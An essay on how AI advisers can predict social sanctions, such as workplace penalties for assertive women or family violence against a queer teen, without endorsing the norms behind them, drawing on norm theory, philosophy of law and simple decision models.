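# Modeling social sanctions as costs without endorsing the norms behind them

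## What social norms and sanctions are

Social norms are a group's informal rules about things like how to queue, what to wear to a funeral, how a woman may speak to her boss, and whom one may love. People who break them often face gossip, lost friends, a missed promotion or, in extreme cases, violence. Anyone advising a person who is thinking of breaking such a rule has to take those penalties into account, and this now includes AI systems, because people ask chatbots for such advice. This is difficult because some of the rules are bad.

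Suppose a woman is deciding whether to ask for higher pay at a firm where people penalise assertive women. Colleagues call such women difficult, and managers hold it against them at the next promotion round. A man who asked in the same words would not be penalised. She thinks this is unfair, but she is right to expect the penalty. The example is hypothetical and is not evidence of how common such firms are.

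A more dangerous case comes from *The Colorful Future of LLMs* (Lissak, Calderon and colleagues, 2024), a study of chatbots as a source of support for queer teenagers. A 16-year-old lesbian asks how to come out to her older brother, who she says hates gays and lesbians and wants to kill them. Such threats are sometimes serious. Lissak and colleagues cite a case in Israel in June 2023, when a man murdered his sister because of her queer identity and appearance.

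### Bicchieri's definition

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri has given a definition of social norms that is precise enough to apply to both cases. It appears in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). She starts from a rule R, a type of situation S and a population P. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P meets two conditions:

1. *Contingency.* They know that R exists and applies to situations of type S.
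2. *Conditional preference.* They prefer to follow R in those situations, on condition that
   - (a) they believe that enough people in P follow R (*empirical expectations*), and either
   - (b) they believe that enough people in P expect them to follow R (*normative expectations*), or
   - (b′) they believe all of (b), and also that those people prefer them to conform and may sanction what they do (*normative expectations with sanctions*).

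"Expect" in (b) means more than "predict". The others think that one *ought* to follow the rule.

At the woman's firm, R might be "women here do not press for more money". She has seen few women do it, which is her empirical expectation. She also believes that her manager and most of her colleagues think a woman ought not to, which is her normative expectation. Her preference for following the rule is conditional because she would ask too if she found out that every woman on her floor had negotiated and nobody had minded. People differ in how many others they count as "enough", so one woman may speak up where a colleague with the same information stays silent.

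The definition doesn't require people who follow a norm to approve of it. Some conform because they accept that others have a legitimate claim on them, and some only because they fear punishment. In Bicchieri's example, many women may dislike wearing the veil and may not believe that anyone ought to, but each believes that enough other people expect it of her. They all comply, and each may mistake the others' compliance for conviction. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, and it can sustain a norm that most people privately dislike.

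A norm can also exist without anyone visibly obeying it. Bicchieri borrows an example from the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, who reported that the Ik, a starving hunter-gatherer people, tried to avoid owing one another favours. They mended leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer to help, and they hunted alone to avoid sharing. As a result, nobody broke or visibly followed the norm of reciprocity. The same could be true at the firm. If women there never raise the subject of pay, no one gets punished for it, and an adviser who looked only for past punishments would conclude that asking is safe.

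One clause of the definition fits the two cases badly. Bicchieri limits S to "mixed-motive" situations, in which people's interests conflict but all could gain by cooperating, as when everyone would like to skip their share of a common task. Norms of fairness and reciprocity help in such situations, but it is hard to see what people gain in common from silencing assertive women or hating lesbians. Bicchieri (2014) grants in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations* that norms of honour killing do not seem to provide any collective good. The definition's conditions about expectations still fit such norms well enough, and they are what matters for predicting what people will do.

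In social norm theory, a person's *reference network* is the people whose conduct and opinions matter to them when they decide whether to follow a norm. The woman's consists of her manager, her team and the promotion committee, and hardly includes her friends from university. The girl probably has several networks. Her parents and brother may form one, and her friends at school another, with a quite different rule about the same disclosure. Bicchieri defines a norm relative to a population because a rule that is a norm in one group can mean nothing in another.

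### Habits, laws and moral convictions

Social norms are easy to confuse with habits and widespread preferences, which also make people behave alike. A habit does not depend on anyone else. Bicchieri, for example, brushes her teeth whether or not other people do. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019), a paper on how robots might represent human norms, illustrates a similar difference between a widespread preference and a norm with two examples from a coffee shop. Taking milk is common, yet nobody minds a customer who drinks coffee black, whereas customers do mind when someone skips the queue.

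A state sets out a law explicitly, including whom it binds and the penalty for breaking it, whereas a social norm usually has no author or date. Bicchieri gives the example of employment, where a contract regulates the relation between employer and employee, but reputation, blacklisting and negative gossip usually influence their behavior more. The woman's contract doesn't forbid her to ask for more. Even if a law protected her from dismissal for asking, her colleagues could still stop inviting her to lunch.

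Moral convictions are harder to separate from norms, and Bicchieri concedes that whether the line is sharp is debatable. Her test is whether people keep a commitment after learning that others do not share it. "I did not pay my dues because nobody pays" is a passable excuse, but a soldier who killed prisoners cannot excuse himself by saying that his comrades did the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) distinguishes a personal normative belief, which is what I think people ought to do, from a normative expectation, which is what I think others believe people ought to do. Often only the normative expectation affects behaviour. The entry cites a 1969 study by Warner and DeFleur, who found that whether people discriminated depended mainly on their belief about what society says one should do, rather than on their own view of it.

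That finding matters for both cases because it applies to the people who punish as well as to those who might defy a norm. Some of the woman's colleagues may penalise assertive women without personally minding them. The brother may hate out of a conviction he would hold even if no one shared it, in which case his relatives' opinions won't change his mind. Or he may believe that the men around him expect a brother to act, in which case someone he respects might be able to stop him. The girl's message isn't enough to tell which is true. Strictly speaking, his threat is a sanction for breaking a social norm only if it enforces a shared rule. She is in danger either way, but an adviser would want to know whether the rule is shared, because if it is, other relatives may side with him.

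### Sanctions and metanorms

A *sanction* is a penalty that other people impose for breaking a norm. Bicchieri also counts rewards, such as praise and status, as positive sanctions. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* groups everyday punishments into gossip, social exclusion and confrontation. Gossiping about offenders or avoiding them carries less risk of retaliation because it doesn't require facing them. Confrontation can be verbal or physical, and its worst form is the violence that the brother threatens.

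Indirect sanctions are the easiest for an adviser to miss. A woman may never learn that a colleague described her as pushy to the promotion committee, and notice only that she is still in the same job two years later.

Scholars disagree about whether norms need sanctions. Early rational-choice models explained compliance as a way to avoid punishment and collect rewards. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that people often follow norms even when they are completely anonymous and have almost no chance of being caught. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* leaves sanctions out of its definition because a norm nobody has ever had to enforce is still a norm. Bicchieri's alternatives (b) and (b′) allow for both people who comply because of sanctions and people who comply without them. Norms and sanctions can therefore vary separately, so an adviser has to estimate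 the penalty in each case instead of assuming that every norm carries one.

A *metanorm* is a shared expectation about who may or should punish a breach of a norm, and how. The political scientist Robert Axelrod used the idea to explain why people punish breaches even though doing so burdens the punisher and benefits everybody else. On his account, they punish because others expect them to. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, this raises the same puzzle again, because somebody then has to enforce the metanorm. Whatever their origin, metanorms exist and researchers can measure them.

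Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2021), in *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies*, asked 22,863 people to rate how appropriate various responses to norm violations would be. The violations were mostly small, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral. In every country, the worse people thought the behaviour was, the more appropriate they tended to find it to confront the offender or gossip about them. Doing nothing got the highest rating in 31 countries, and an angry remark did in the other 26. People rated physical confrontation as more acceptable in countries with less gender equality (a correlation of −0.72) and lower incomes (−0.67), while gossip showed the opposite pattern. People also reported using a sanction more where they approved of it more, with correlations between 0.40 and 0.60.

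These findings come from convenience samples and country averages, so they can't be used to predict what one man will do to his sister. They do show that an adviser cannot infer the penalty from the norm alone, because the same act of defiance may lead to gossip in one place and physical violence in another.

How people react to a breach also depends on how close they are to the person who committed it. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, had 871 people judge 450 everyday breaches and say how observers would and should react. Verbal or physical confrontation made up 35% of the responses when the observer was family or a close friend, 12.5% for coworkers and acquaintances, and 8% for strangers. Doing nothing rose from 22% to 38% to 60% across the same groups. Rai and colleagues, including Bicchieri, explain this by standing, meaning that relatives have a recognised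 right to confront, while a stranger who did so would be breaking a norm too. On that account, the girl's brother is the kind of person most likely to confront her openly, and the woman's colleagues are more likely to talk behind her back.

The same raters agreed that people *would* gossip but not that they *should*. So people can expect a sanction while disapproving of it, as the woman at the firm does.

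### The adviser's question

The advisers discussed here are mostly language models. A language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a text. Developers first train it to predict the next word, or piece of a word, across an enormous body of text, adjusting it when its predictions are wrong. This stage is called pre-training, and it produces a *base model*, which continues any text in the style of the writing it learned from. Most developers then train the model further on human preferences. They show it examples of good answers, or they ask people to compare its answers and then adjust it towards the kind that people prefer. ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on models with this further training.

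Norms can enter a model during both pre-training and further training. Pre-training text contains its writers' prejudices, which a base model can reproduce. Further training adds the preferences of raters. Lissak and colleagues, citing work by Hannah Rose Kirk and others, note that these raters have been a small number of mostly Western workers. A model shaped by them may respond warmly to a girl's sexuality but have little information about her household.

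Can a system like this count a penalty as a predicted consequence, as it would bad weather, without in any sense endorsing the norm that produces it? An adviser can fail in two ways.

An adviser can treat the norm as a reason in itself. Such an adviser tells the woman only that pressing for money is not how things are done at her firm. If many women follow that advice, each one's silence confirms the others' belief that women do not ask, and the norm becomes more entrenched. The robot design in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* shows how software could come to treat norms this way. The design represents norms as instructions, and a prohibition stops the robot from pursuing a goal. The robot estimates how strongly the community demands compliance partly from how harshly people punish breaches, and when norms conflict it gives priority to the stronger demand. This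 is sensible for a robot clearing tables in a cafeteria, but it would be perverse in an adviser to the girl, because the adviser would count the brother's threat as evidence that the rule against her deserves more obedience.

The opposite error is to leave the sanction out, as ChatGPT did in 2023. When Lissak and colleagues first asked it the girl's question, they did not mention her brother's views, and the chatbot told her to pick a quiet place, rehearse what she wanted to say and be patient with his reaction. When they added that he wanted to kill gays and lesbians, it replied instead that coming out to him might not be safe for now and suggested that she turn to other people she trusted. That answer put her safety first without criticizing her for being a lesbian. Lissak and colleagues still fault the chatbot for not asking about the brother before it gave her advice.

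## Describing a norm versus endorsing it

Lawyers have always had to advise clients about rules the lawyers may think are wrong. Philosophers of law have therefore worked out in some detail what a person commits to by describing a rule, predicting its penalties, or telling someone what it requires. Most of their conclusions also apply to informal rules.

### Holmes's bad man

In *The Path of the Law* (1897), the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes said that people pay lawyers to predict when the courts will use the power of the state against them. To learn the law and nothing else, he said, one should look at it as a "bad man" who cares only about the material consequences would. He is indifferent to his neighbours' ethics but wants to keep his money and stay out of jail. Seen this way, a legal duty is just a prediction that a court will make him suffer if he does certain things.

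Holmes's bad man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount on the same act, and he doesn't care whether the law describes the act in terms of praise or blame. Holmes called this washing the idea of duty with "cynical acid".

Good people can ask the bad man's question too. A woman who wants higher pay at a firm that penalises assertive women could ask what her colleagues will do to her if she asks for it, and how likely they are to do it. The answer would count a lost promotion as a reason against asking, but not any supposed wrongness in asking. She can use that answer and still think the arrangement unfair. Holmes pointed out that courts do enforce wrong statutes, and that a state may be unable to enforce a statute for reasons unrelated to its merits. As an example of the latter, he recalled a Professor Agassiz saying that Germans would revolt if two cents were added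 to the price of a glass of beer.

Holmes denied being a cynic. He asked his listeners to imagine themselves indifferent to "other and greater things" only while they studied law. But he also claimed, much more boldly, that a legal duty is *nothing but* a prediction. Luban (1997), in *The Bad Man and the Good Lawyer*, warns that Holmes's liking for radical rhetoric led him to overstate his intended conclusions. One can accept the bad man's question as a method without believing that rules consist of predicted penalties.

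### Hart's two points of view

The British philosopher H.L.A. Hart attacked the bolder claim in *Law as the Union of Primary and Secondary Rules*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a gunman who orders a man to hand over his money. We would say that the victim *was obliged* to hand it over, but not that he *had an obligation* to. "He was obliged" mostly describes his beliefs and motives. He feared harm and acted to avoid it. The harm must also be serious compared with what he would lose by obeying, so the threat of a pinch would not be enough, and there must be reasonable grounds to think the gunman would carry out the threat.

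An obligation depends on a rule and can remain when there is no fear of punishment. Someone who has bribed the police and has no chance of being caught may still have an obligation to report for military service. We can say this without contradiction, so "obligation" doesn't mean "likely to suffer".

Hart's main objection to the predictive theory is that it covers only the likelihood of hostility after a breach, while people who live by a rule take the breach as a reason for hostility. He used *internal point of view* for the view of a member who accepts a rule and uses it as a guide, and *external point of view* for the view of an observer who does not accept it.

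An external observer who records only behaviour can learn from watching a traffic light that cars will probably stop when it turns red. To him the light is a sign that they will stop, as clouds are a sign of rain. A more attentive observer would add that drivers treat the red light as a signal to stop, and so as a reason for stopping. He can report this without accepting the rule himself. Carpentier, in *Legal Statements* (2023), calls statements about behaviour and likely penalties *radical* external statements, and statements that also report the group's acceptance *moderate* external statements.

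Hart conceded that an observer who records only behaviour could predict hostile reactions fairly well, and could use that knowledge to live in the group without getting into trouble. But the observer's method depends on having seen breaches, so it fails at a firm where no woman has ever asked for more money. An observer who knows that the managers think women ought not to ask can still expect trouble if one does.

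In *What Is the Internal Point of View?* (2006), Shapiro reads Hart's "acceptance" of a rule as a practical commitment that does not require moral approval. People who accept a rule intend to follow it, criticise those who break it using words like "ought" and "wrong", and do not object when others criticise them in the same way. They may have any motive, and a judge might apply the law simply to collect a salary. Shapiro quotes a passage in which Hart wrote that people can accept rules out of deference to tradition while realising that the rules are morally objectionable.

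Suppose a manager thinks it unfair to penalise assertive women, but marks them down because that is how managers at the firm assess people. In Hart's sense, he accepts the norm without approving of it. The philosopher Joseph Raz disagreed, Carpentier explains, because he held that sincerely accepting a norm is a moral commitment, and that someone who accepts one only for his own purposes makes that commitment insincerely. The women lose the same promotions whichever philosopher is right about the manager's state of mind.

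### Raz's detached statements

Raz noticed that people often say "ought" from a point of view they do not share. McBride (2017), in *Detached Statements*, quotes Raz's best-known example. An Orthodox Jew who doesn't know his religious law very well asks a Catholic friend who is an expert in Rabbinical law what he should do, meaning what his religion requires. The friend tells him, and both men know that the friend isn't saying what he thinks the other really ought to do.

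Raz called this a *detached* statement. A *committed* statement can use the same words, but its speaker accepts the norm. In another of Raz's examples, he warns a vegetarian friend at a dinner party, "You should not eat this dish", because it contains meat. Raz himself sees nothing wrong with eating meat.

A detached statement does more than report what a group believes. When a Catholic applies Rabbinical law to a particular problem, his friend can act on the answer. Carpentier describes the speaker as adopting a point of view he does not share in order to guide someone's behaviour.

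Philosophers disagree about what such a sentence means. Luís Duarte d'Almeida has called detached statements "either pointless or uninformative". McBride defends them by treating them as conditionals, and he takes care over where the "ought" goes. Write *I* for "you intend to follow Orthodox law", *X* for "you do what that law requires here", and O( ) for "you ought to make it true that". There are two possible readings:

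- Narrow scope: *I* → O(*X*). If you intend to follow Orthodox law, then you ought to do X.
- Wide scope: O(*I* → *X*). You ought to make it true that, if you intend to follow Orthodox law, you do X.

On the narrow reading, having the intention gives a man a duty to do X. McBride rejects this because an intention can't create a duty by itself. On the wide reading, the man can comply either by doing X or by giving up the intention. McBride's example is a man who intends to be a serial killer. He could comply by murdering several people or by dropping his plan, and he should drop it because of the moral rule against murder. Raz didn't accept a conditional analysis. Carpentier reports that, for Raz, the speaker speaks on the assumption that the norm is valid.

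On McBride's reading, a detached "you ought not to press for money" leaves the woman at the firm free to stop caring about the firm's rule, but it may still be the wrong thing to tell her. She never chose the rule and probably already knows what it demands, so she needs to know what will happen if she breaks it. The Orthodox man, by contrast, has chosen his law and wants to keep it, so he needs to know what it requires. If his friend told him that nobody from the synagogue would find out, that would not answer his question.

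The table shows how the statements differ when people make them about her firm.

| Kind of statement | Example | What the speaker takes on |
|---|---|---|
| Radical external | "Most women who pressed for a raise here missed the next promotion." | A claim about behaviour |
| Moderate external | "Managers here think women ought not to press for money, and they hold it against those who do." | A claim about behaviour and attitudes |
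| Detached | "You ought not to press for money here", from a consultant who both sides know rejects the rule | A claim about what the rule requires |
| Committed | "You ought not to press for money here", from a manager who believes it | Acceptance of the rule |

The last two rows contain the same words, so the listener has to know whether the speaker endorses the norm. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, relies on this kind of shared understanding. When a user asks what a tarot card means, Claude may simply explain the card. Anthropic does not count this as deceptive, because the context makes clear that Claude is answering within the practice of tarot, and the user can always ask what Claude thinks of tarot's predictive power. Anthropic asks for more care where the answer could do harm, as with alternative medicine.

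Advice about a restrictive norm seems closer to the medical case. The Orthodox man knows that his friend is a Catholic, but someone who asks a chatbot about family honour may not know whether it accepts the family's rule. She could read a sentence as committed when the chatbot's developers would regard it as detached.

### The argument from prediction

The case for separating the prediction of a penalty from approval of the norm is short:

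1. A sanction is an event, and the norm is one of its causes.
2. Predicting an event does not commit anyone to approving of its causes.
3. Therefore, predicting a sanction does not commit anyone to approving of the norm.

Calling an act a sanction makes a claim about the reasons of the people who impose it. A colleague who leaves the woman out of lunch is sanctioning her only if he does so because she broke the rule, and not, for example, because he ran out of chairs. An observer can report those reasons without sharing them, in a moderate external statement.

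Word choice is a bigger danger. Holmes complained that legal language is full of terms drawn from morals, which make it easy to confuse the two subjects without noticing. An adviser can make a similar mistake by writing "your colleagues may react badly to your pushiness", which predicts the reaction but also agrees that the person is pushy, instead of "your colleagues may call you pushy", which only predicts it.

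Some costs of breaking a norm are not sanctions, because nobody else imposes them. Hart counted shame, remorse and guilt among the pressures behind rules, and the woman might feel guilty after asking even if nobody minded. An adviser can foresee that guilt without thinking she has anything to feel guilty about.

A weather forecaster can clearly predict a flood without approving of it. Social forecasts differ because people hear them and react in ways that can affect the outcome. If a trusted adviser tells every woman at a firm that asking for money ends careers there, fewer will ask, and the rule against asking may look firmer than before. The forecast would then have helped bring about what it described. That is a good reason to be careful about forecasts, but it does not show that the adviser approves of the rule.

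Someone might also suspect an adviser of endorsing a norm if the adviser lists every penalty for defying it but never mentions what a woman loses by staying quiet. That suspicion might be justified, but it would rest on what the adviser chose to leave out. Each prediction could still be accurate and neutral.

Hart objected to Holmes that pure prediction misdescribes people for whom a rule is a reason. An adviser that only predicts penalties would therefore misunderstand them, unless its description also included their acceptance of the rule. A model of the firm could record, for each colleague, whether he thinks women ought not to ask, what he believes the others think, and what he would do to a woman who asked. The system can hold these beliefs about the colleagues without sharing theirs. Shapiro points out that Hart himself, as a theorist, described rules from outside by attending to how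 insiders see them. Hart's objection defeats the theory that rules are only predicted penalties, and taking it seriously improves an observer's predictions, but it doesn't show that an accurate observer has to accept the rules.

An adviser can also misdescribe the person asking if it assumes that everyone follows norms only to avoid sanctions. An Orthodox Jew, for example, would want to keep Jewish law even if no one were watching.

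It isn't always possible to describe a norm mechanically. McBride concedes that working out what Rabbinical law requires may involve difficult interpretation, and sometimes moral judgement. Informal norms are often vaguer still. To decide whether one polite email about salary counts as pressing for money, an adviser may have to reason for a while as the managers would. Novelists reason this way about villains and then stop, so it is clearly possible. Whether a language model trained on prejudiced writing reliably stops is an empirical question. The argument can't settle it, because it shows only that predicting a penalty doesn't require approving of it, and a system might still do both.

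### Three ways to ratify a norm

The conclusion also applies only to approval, which means believing that a norm is justified or valuing conformity to it for its own sake. People can *ratify* a norm (add to its standing or force) without approving of it, by expressing approval, giving effect to the norm, or sustaining it.

An adviser *expresses approval* if it tells the woman, "It's good that you're not one of those pushy types." It makes little difference to her whether the adviser privately agrees, and a chatbot may not have a private opinion. Some philosophers of language even hold that an utterance can itself put a norm into effect, which would make careless wording more serious.

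*Giving effect* to a norm means making a decision that puts the norm's burden on someone else. Suppose a manager is choosing between a man and a woman to lead a negotiation with a client who dislikes assertive women. He correctly predicts that the client will take its business elsewhere if he sends the woman, so he sends the man, though he finds the client's attitude contemptible. She has lost the assignment because of a norm he doesn't endorse. Holmes's bad man never faces this problem because he asks only what other people will do to him. Judges do, as the US Supreme Court did in *Palmore v. Sidoti* (1984), a custody case in which the central issue was other people's racial prejudice.

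*Sustaining* a norm means making it more likely to persist. If the woman heeds an accurate warning and keeps quiet, her silence may help the rule persist, even though neither she nor the adviser approves of it. The argument from prediction doesn't address how often one person's compliance has this effect.

An adviser can avoid one of these and still do another. It may plainly call the rule unfair but help sustain it anyway, if most of the women it warns stay silent. The manager gave effect to the client's norm without saying anything in its favour. Checking a system's answers for approving language is therefore not enough to show that the system doesn't ratify a norm.

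### What "you should comply" can mean

Suppose the adviser concludes, "You should comply." This could be practical advice that keeping quiet will serve you best, given what you want and what your colleagues would do. It could also be a moral judgement that the rule deserves to be followed. Out of context, it might be a detached statement of what the rule requires.

One way to tell prudence from morality is to imagine the penalty gone. If the woman learns that her manager is leaving and that his successor doesn't mind being asked, the prudent advice no longer applies. The moral judgement would still stand, just as a man who bribes his way out of military service is still obliged to report.

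Another way is to see what the speaker can add without sounding odd. *Moore's Paradox and Normative Detachment* discusses the philosopher Richard Hare's test, on which an "ought" judgement is moral only if making it necessarily involves the speaker's own adherence. "You should keep quiet, though I see nothing wrong with asking" makes sense as prudent advice but sounds confused as a moral judgement. Raz's view makes the test harder to apply, because he thought people can make even moral judgements in a detached way.

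The woman cannot run these tests on a single sentence in a chat window, but the adviser can remove her doubt. Carpentier describes the philosopher Richard Holton's proposal that "legally you ought to" only suggests "morally you ought to", and that a speaker can cancel the suggestion. If prudent advice works the same way, a few more words would be enough: "Asking now may well lose you the promotion. You'd be within your rights to ask, and it would be unfair of them to hold it against you."

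Advising a woman not to ask for a raise because she would likely be penalized goes beyond predicting the penalty. The penalty gives her reason to keep quiet only if it outweighs what she would gain by asking, and that depends on the size of the raise, whether she has another offer, and how much she minds being disliked. If an adviser told every woman at the firm to keep quiet regardless of these factors, the predicted penalty couldn't be the only reason for the advice.

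## Putting sanctions into a model of a person's choices

A simple decision model can help weigh a penalty against a raise by giving each option an *expected value*. To find it, the modeller multiplies how good or bad each possible result would be for the person by its probability, then adds up the products. The adviser recommends the option with the highest total. Modellers can include a social norm in this calculation in at least three ways. All three can lead an adviser to tell the woman at the firm to keep quiet, but their advice differs once her circumstances change.

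### Three encodings

Let *B* be the expected benefit of an act, *p* the chance that other people impose a sanction for it, and *L* how bad the sanction would be for the person who bears it.

- *Sanction cost.* The act is worth *B* − *pL*. The norm matters only because of what other people may do about a breach.
- *Norm penalty.* The act is worth *B* − *pL* − *N*, where *N* is a charge for breaking the norm as such. *N* stays the same even if nobody would ever react.
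- *Hard constraint.* The modeller deletes the act from the list of options, so it has no value to compare.

In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2019) simulated groups that rely on bystanders to enforce their rules. A potential rule-breaker's only reason to comply is the cost of being punished, so he complies if the bystander is someone who punishes, and otherwise breaks the rule.

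A norm penalty is closer to how *NormAct* (2026) scores AI systems that plan actions for robots and other embodied agents. The benchmark counts how often their plans comply with unspoken norms, such as washing a dish after using it or staying out of private rooms. The planners complied 24.7% of the time without any cue and 63.8% with a cue that stated the specific rule. The benchmark gives credit for compliance itself, which is reasonable for washing dishes but would not be for a rule against women asking for money. The jump in compliance also suggests a risk that an AI adviser told about the firm's rule as background might treat it as an instruction, though the benchmark did not test this.

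Research on how machines can learn limits by watching people often uses hard constraints. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) gives a route through a forbidden place a probability of exactly zero, however much the traveller would gain by taking it.

In psychology, Cushman (2013) draws a related distinction within people, between valuing an action for its intrinsic status ("I must tell George the truth because lying is wrong") and valuing it for its expected consequences. He connects both to reinforcement learning, the study of how people and machines learn from rewards. The first corresponds to learning that attaches value directly to actions that turned out well or badly in the past, and the second to learning that uses a causal model of what an action will lead to. Morris and Cushman (2018), in *A Common Framework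 for Theories of Norm Compliance*, use reinforcement learning to compare rival explanations of why people comply with norms and to identify which variables in a person's decision a norm might alter.

A sanction cost belongs in a causal model. A norm penalty looks more like a value attached directly to the action, but that value needn't be a moral conviction. A woman whose previous bosses punished her for asking may still be reluctant to ask at a firm where she knows nobody would mind.

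### The pay request in numbers

Suppose the woman has a 0.5 chance of gaining 6,000 dollars if she asks for a raise. There is also a 0.3 chance that people at the firm will penalise her, and she considers the penalty as bad as losing 8,000 dollars. Keeping quiet has a value of zero. These numbers are invented.

0.5 × 6,000 − 0.3 × 8,000 = 3,000 − 2,400 = +600

On these numbers she should ask, but by a small margin. Asking breaks even when the chance of a penalty is 3,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.375. If the chance were 0.45, asking would be worth 3,000 − 3,600 = −600, and she should keep quiet. Two advisers who both think the rule is unfair could therefore still disagree about what she should do, because they predict her colleagues' reactions differently.

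Adding a norm penalty of 1,000 dollars lowers the value of asking from +600 to −400, so the advice changes from asking to staying silent, although her colleagues are no more likely to punish her and she wants the money as much as before. The break-even chance also falls, to 2,000 ÷ 8,000 = 0.25. When the real chance is between 0.25 and 0.375, the advice depends on whether the model includes the norm penalty. Above 0.375 the advice is silence with or without the penalty, so somebody who checked only the advice would not notice it.

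The encodings differ further when the situation changes. The firm might start taking pay requests through an outside reviewer who never tells anyone at the firm who asked, so that the chance of a penalty is zero. Or it might discipline managers who retaliate, reducing the chance to 0.1. Or she might have an offer from another employer, so that she could leave if things went badly and the penalty would be equivalent to a loss of only 2,000 dollars for her.

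| Situation | Sanction cost only | With a norm penalty of 1,000 | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | +600 | −400 | Asking is not an option |
| The request is secret | +3,000 | +2,000 | Asking is not an option |
| Enforcement weakens | +2,200 | +1,200 | Asking is not an option |
| She can leave | +2,400 | +1,400 | Asking is not an option |

Only the hard constraint is unaffected by any of these changes. Under the norm penalty, the advice can change, but the charge stays at 1,000 dollars in every row. Whether that charge should still apply if she moves to the other employer depends on how the modeller defined it. A charge for breaking this firm's rule should end when she leaves, while a charge for being a woman who presses for money would still apply in the new job.

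Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, object to models that depend on payoffs of this kind. They argue that small shifts in the ordering of the payoffs can change the results dramatically, yet modellers have little basis for choosing them and must reduce complex real situations to a few numbers. They also think people mostly follow norms automatically, by doing what someone like them does in a situation like this, rather than by calculating. They don't deny that incentives affect behaviour.

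The point about automatic behaviour matters more for predicting what the woman's colleagues will do than for advising her, because she can use arithmetic to check a decision even if she doesn't normally decide that way. The objection about the numbers is harder to answer, since moving one probability in the example from 0.3 to 0.45 reversed the advice. An adviser can partly deal with this by giving her the break-even probability of a penalty instead of a total. She may have no idea whether asking is worth 600 dollars, but she might well have a view on whether the chance of a penalty is above or below three in eight.

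### The zero-sanction test

The secret request in the table is an example of a *zero-sanction test*. The tester sets the chance of a sanction to zero, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the model still counts anything against defying the norm. With only a sanction cost, asking is worth 3,000 dollars. The model with the norm penalty fails the test because it deducts 1,000 dollars for breaking the norm, which makes asking worth 2,000. A hard constraint also fails, because it leaves asking off the list even when nobody would object.

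A tester who looks only at the advice could miss the norm penalty here, because both models now lead to the same advice, which is to ask. The penalty would show up with a smaller raise. If the raise were worth 1,500 dollars, a 0.5 chance of it would be worth 750. Without the norm penalty the advice would still be to ask, but with it the value of asking would be −250 and the advice would be not to make a request that nobody minds.

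The test can also miss a bias in the forecast. Suppose a system puts the chance of a penalty at 0.425 instead of the correct 0.3. Asking is then worth 3,000 − 3,400 = −400, the same as with the norm penalty. But when the tester sets the chance to zero, the value rises to 3,000 and the system passes. A system that overstates how bad the penalty would be can pass in the same way. To catch either error, someone has to compare the system's forecasts with what people actually do to women who ask.

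A charge that remains after the test may be correct. If someone jumps a queue and nobody complains, the people behind still wait longer, and a good model should count that. It should also count any guilt the woman feels about asking, since that makes her worse off. The tester should look for a remaining charge that reflects neither harm to anyone nor anything the person herself cares about.

The meaning of "no sanction" is also less obvious than it seems. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) counts any utterance or action that conveys social approval or disapproval as a sanction, so a frown would be enough. A tester who rules out lost promotions but forgets about cold looks has therefore not set the chance of a sanction to zero. The paper also defines norms by patterns of sanctioning, so a rule that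 nobody sanctions even with a frown is no longer a norm, and a leftover charge would penalise her for breaking a norm that no longer exists. On Bicchieri's definition, which doesn't require sanctions, the norm could survive. The charge needs a justification under either definition.

Language models usually have no separate setting for the chance of a sanction, so a tester has to change the story instead, for example by adding that the old managers have left and the new ones welcome such requests. This may not lower the model's estimate of that chance. If the model still advises silence, the cause could be a norm penalty or a forecast that the new managers don't mean what they say.

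### Telling fear from an internalised norm

The test is harder to run on a person. Suppose three women at the firm never ask for more money. One thinks the rule is nonsense but puts the chance of a penalty at 0.45. Another puts the chance at 0.3 but has internalised the rule, and would feel as bad about breaking it as about losing 1,000 dollars. The third is happy with her salary. An observer who saw only their behaviour could not tell which woman had which reason.

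Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a much more general version of this. They model a person as a *reward function*, which represents what the person wants, and a *planner*, which turns those wants into behaviour, including any mistakes and biases. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to work out both.

Their first result is that any behaviour fits any reward function, because for any behaviour there is a possible planner that produces it whatever the person wants. A woman's silence therefore fits both the theory that she doesn't care about money and the theory that she is desperate for a raise but very bad at pursuing what she wants. Watching her longer doesn't solve the problem, because the result holds even for an observer who already knows what she would do in every situation.

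Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's choices does not rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward function together. By this measure, the simplest explanations include one in which the person wants nothing and just happens to behave as she does, and another in which she wants to perform exactly the actions she performs, each for its own sake. Any sensible explanation also has an opposite of about the same length, in which she wants the reverse and is reliably bad at getting it.

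They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about what people are likely to want and how rational they are. These are not social norms. People rely on such assumptions whenever they judge one another. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a strong hand. She may want his money and think her cards are better. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win and think, from his confidence, that his cards are better. Her call fits both motives. We could tell them apart by watching her in other situations, such as when she knows Bob's cards, but only by assuming that she sensibly pursues whatever she wants.

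Methods that learn constraints from behaviour also have to make such assumptions. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) describes an observer who already knows the person's reward and infers the constraint that explains why the person doesn't collect more of it. An observer who assumes that all three women want more money will attribute each woman's silence to a constraint, and will be wrong about the one who is happy with her salary.

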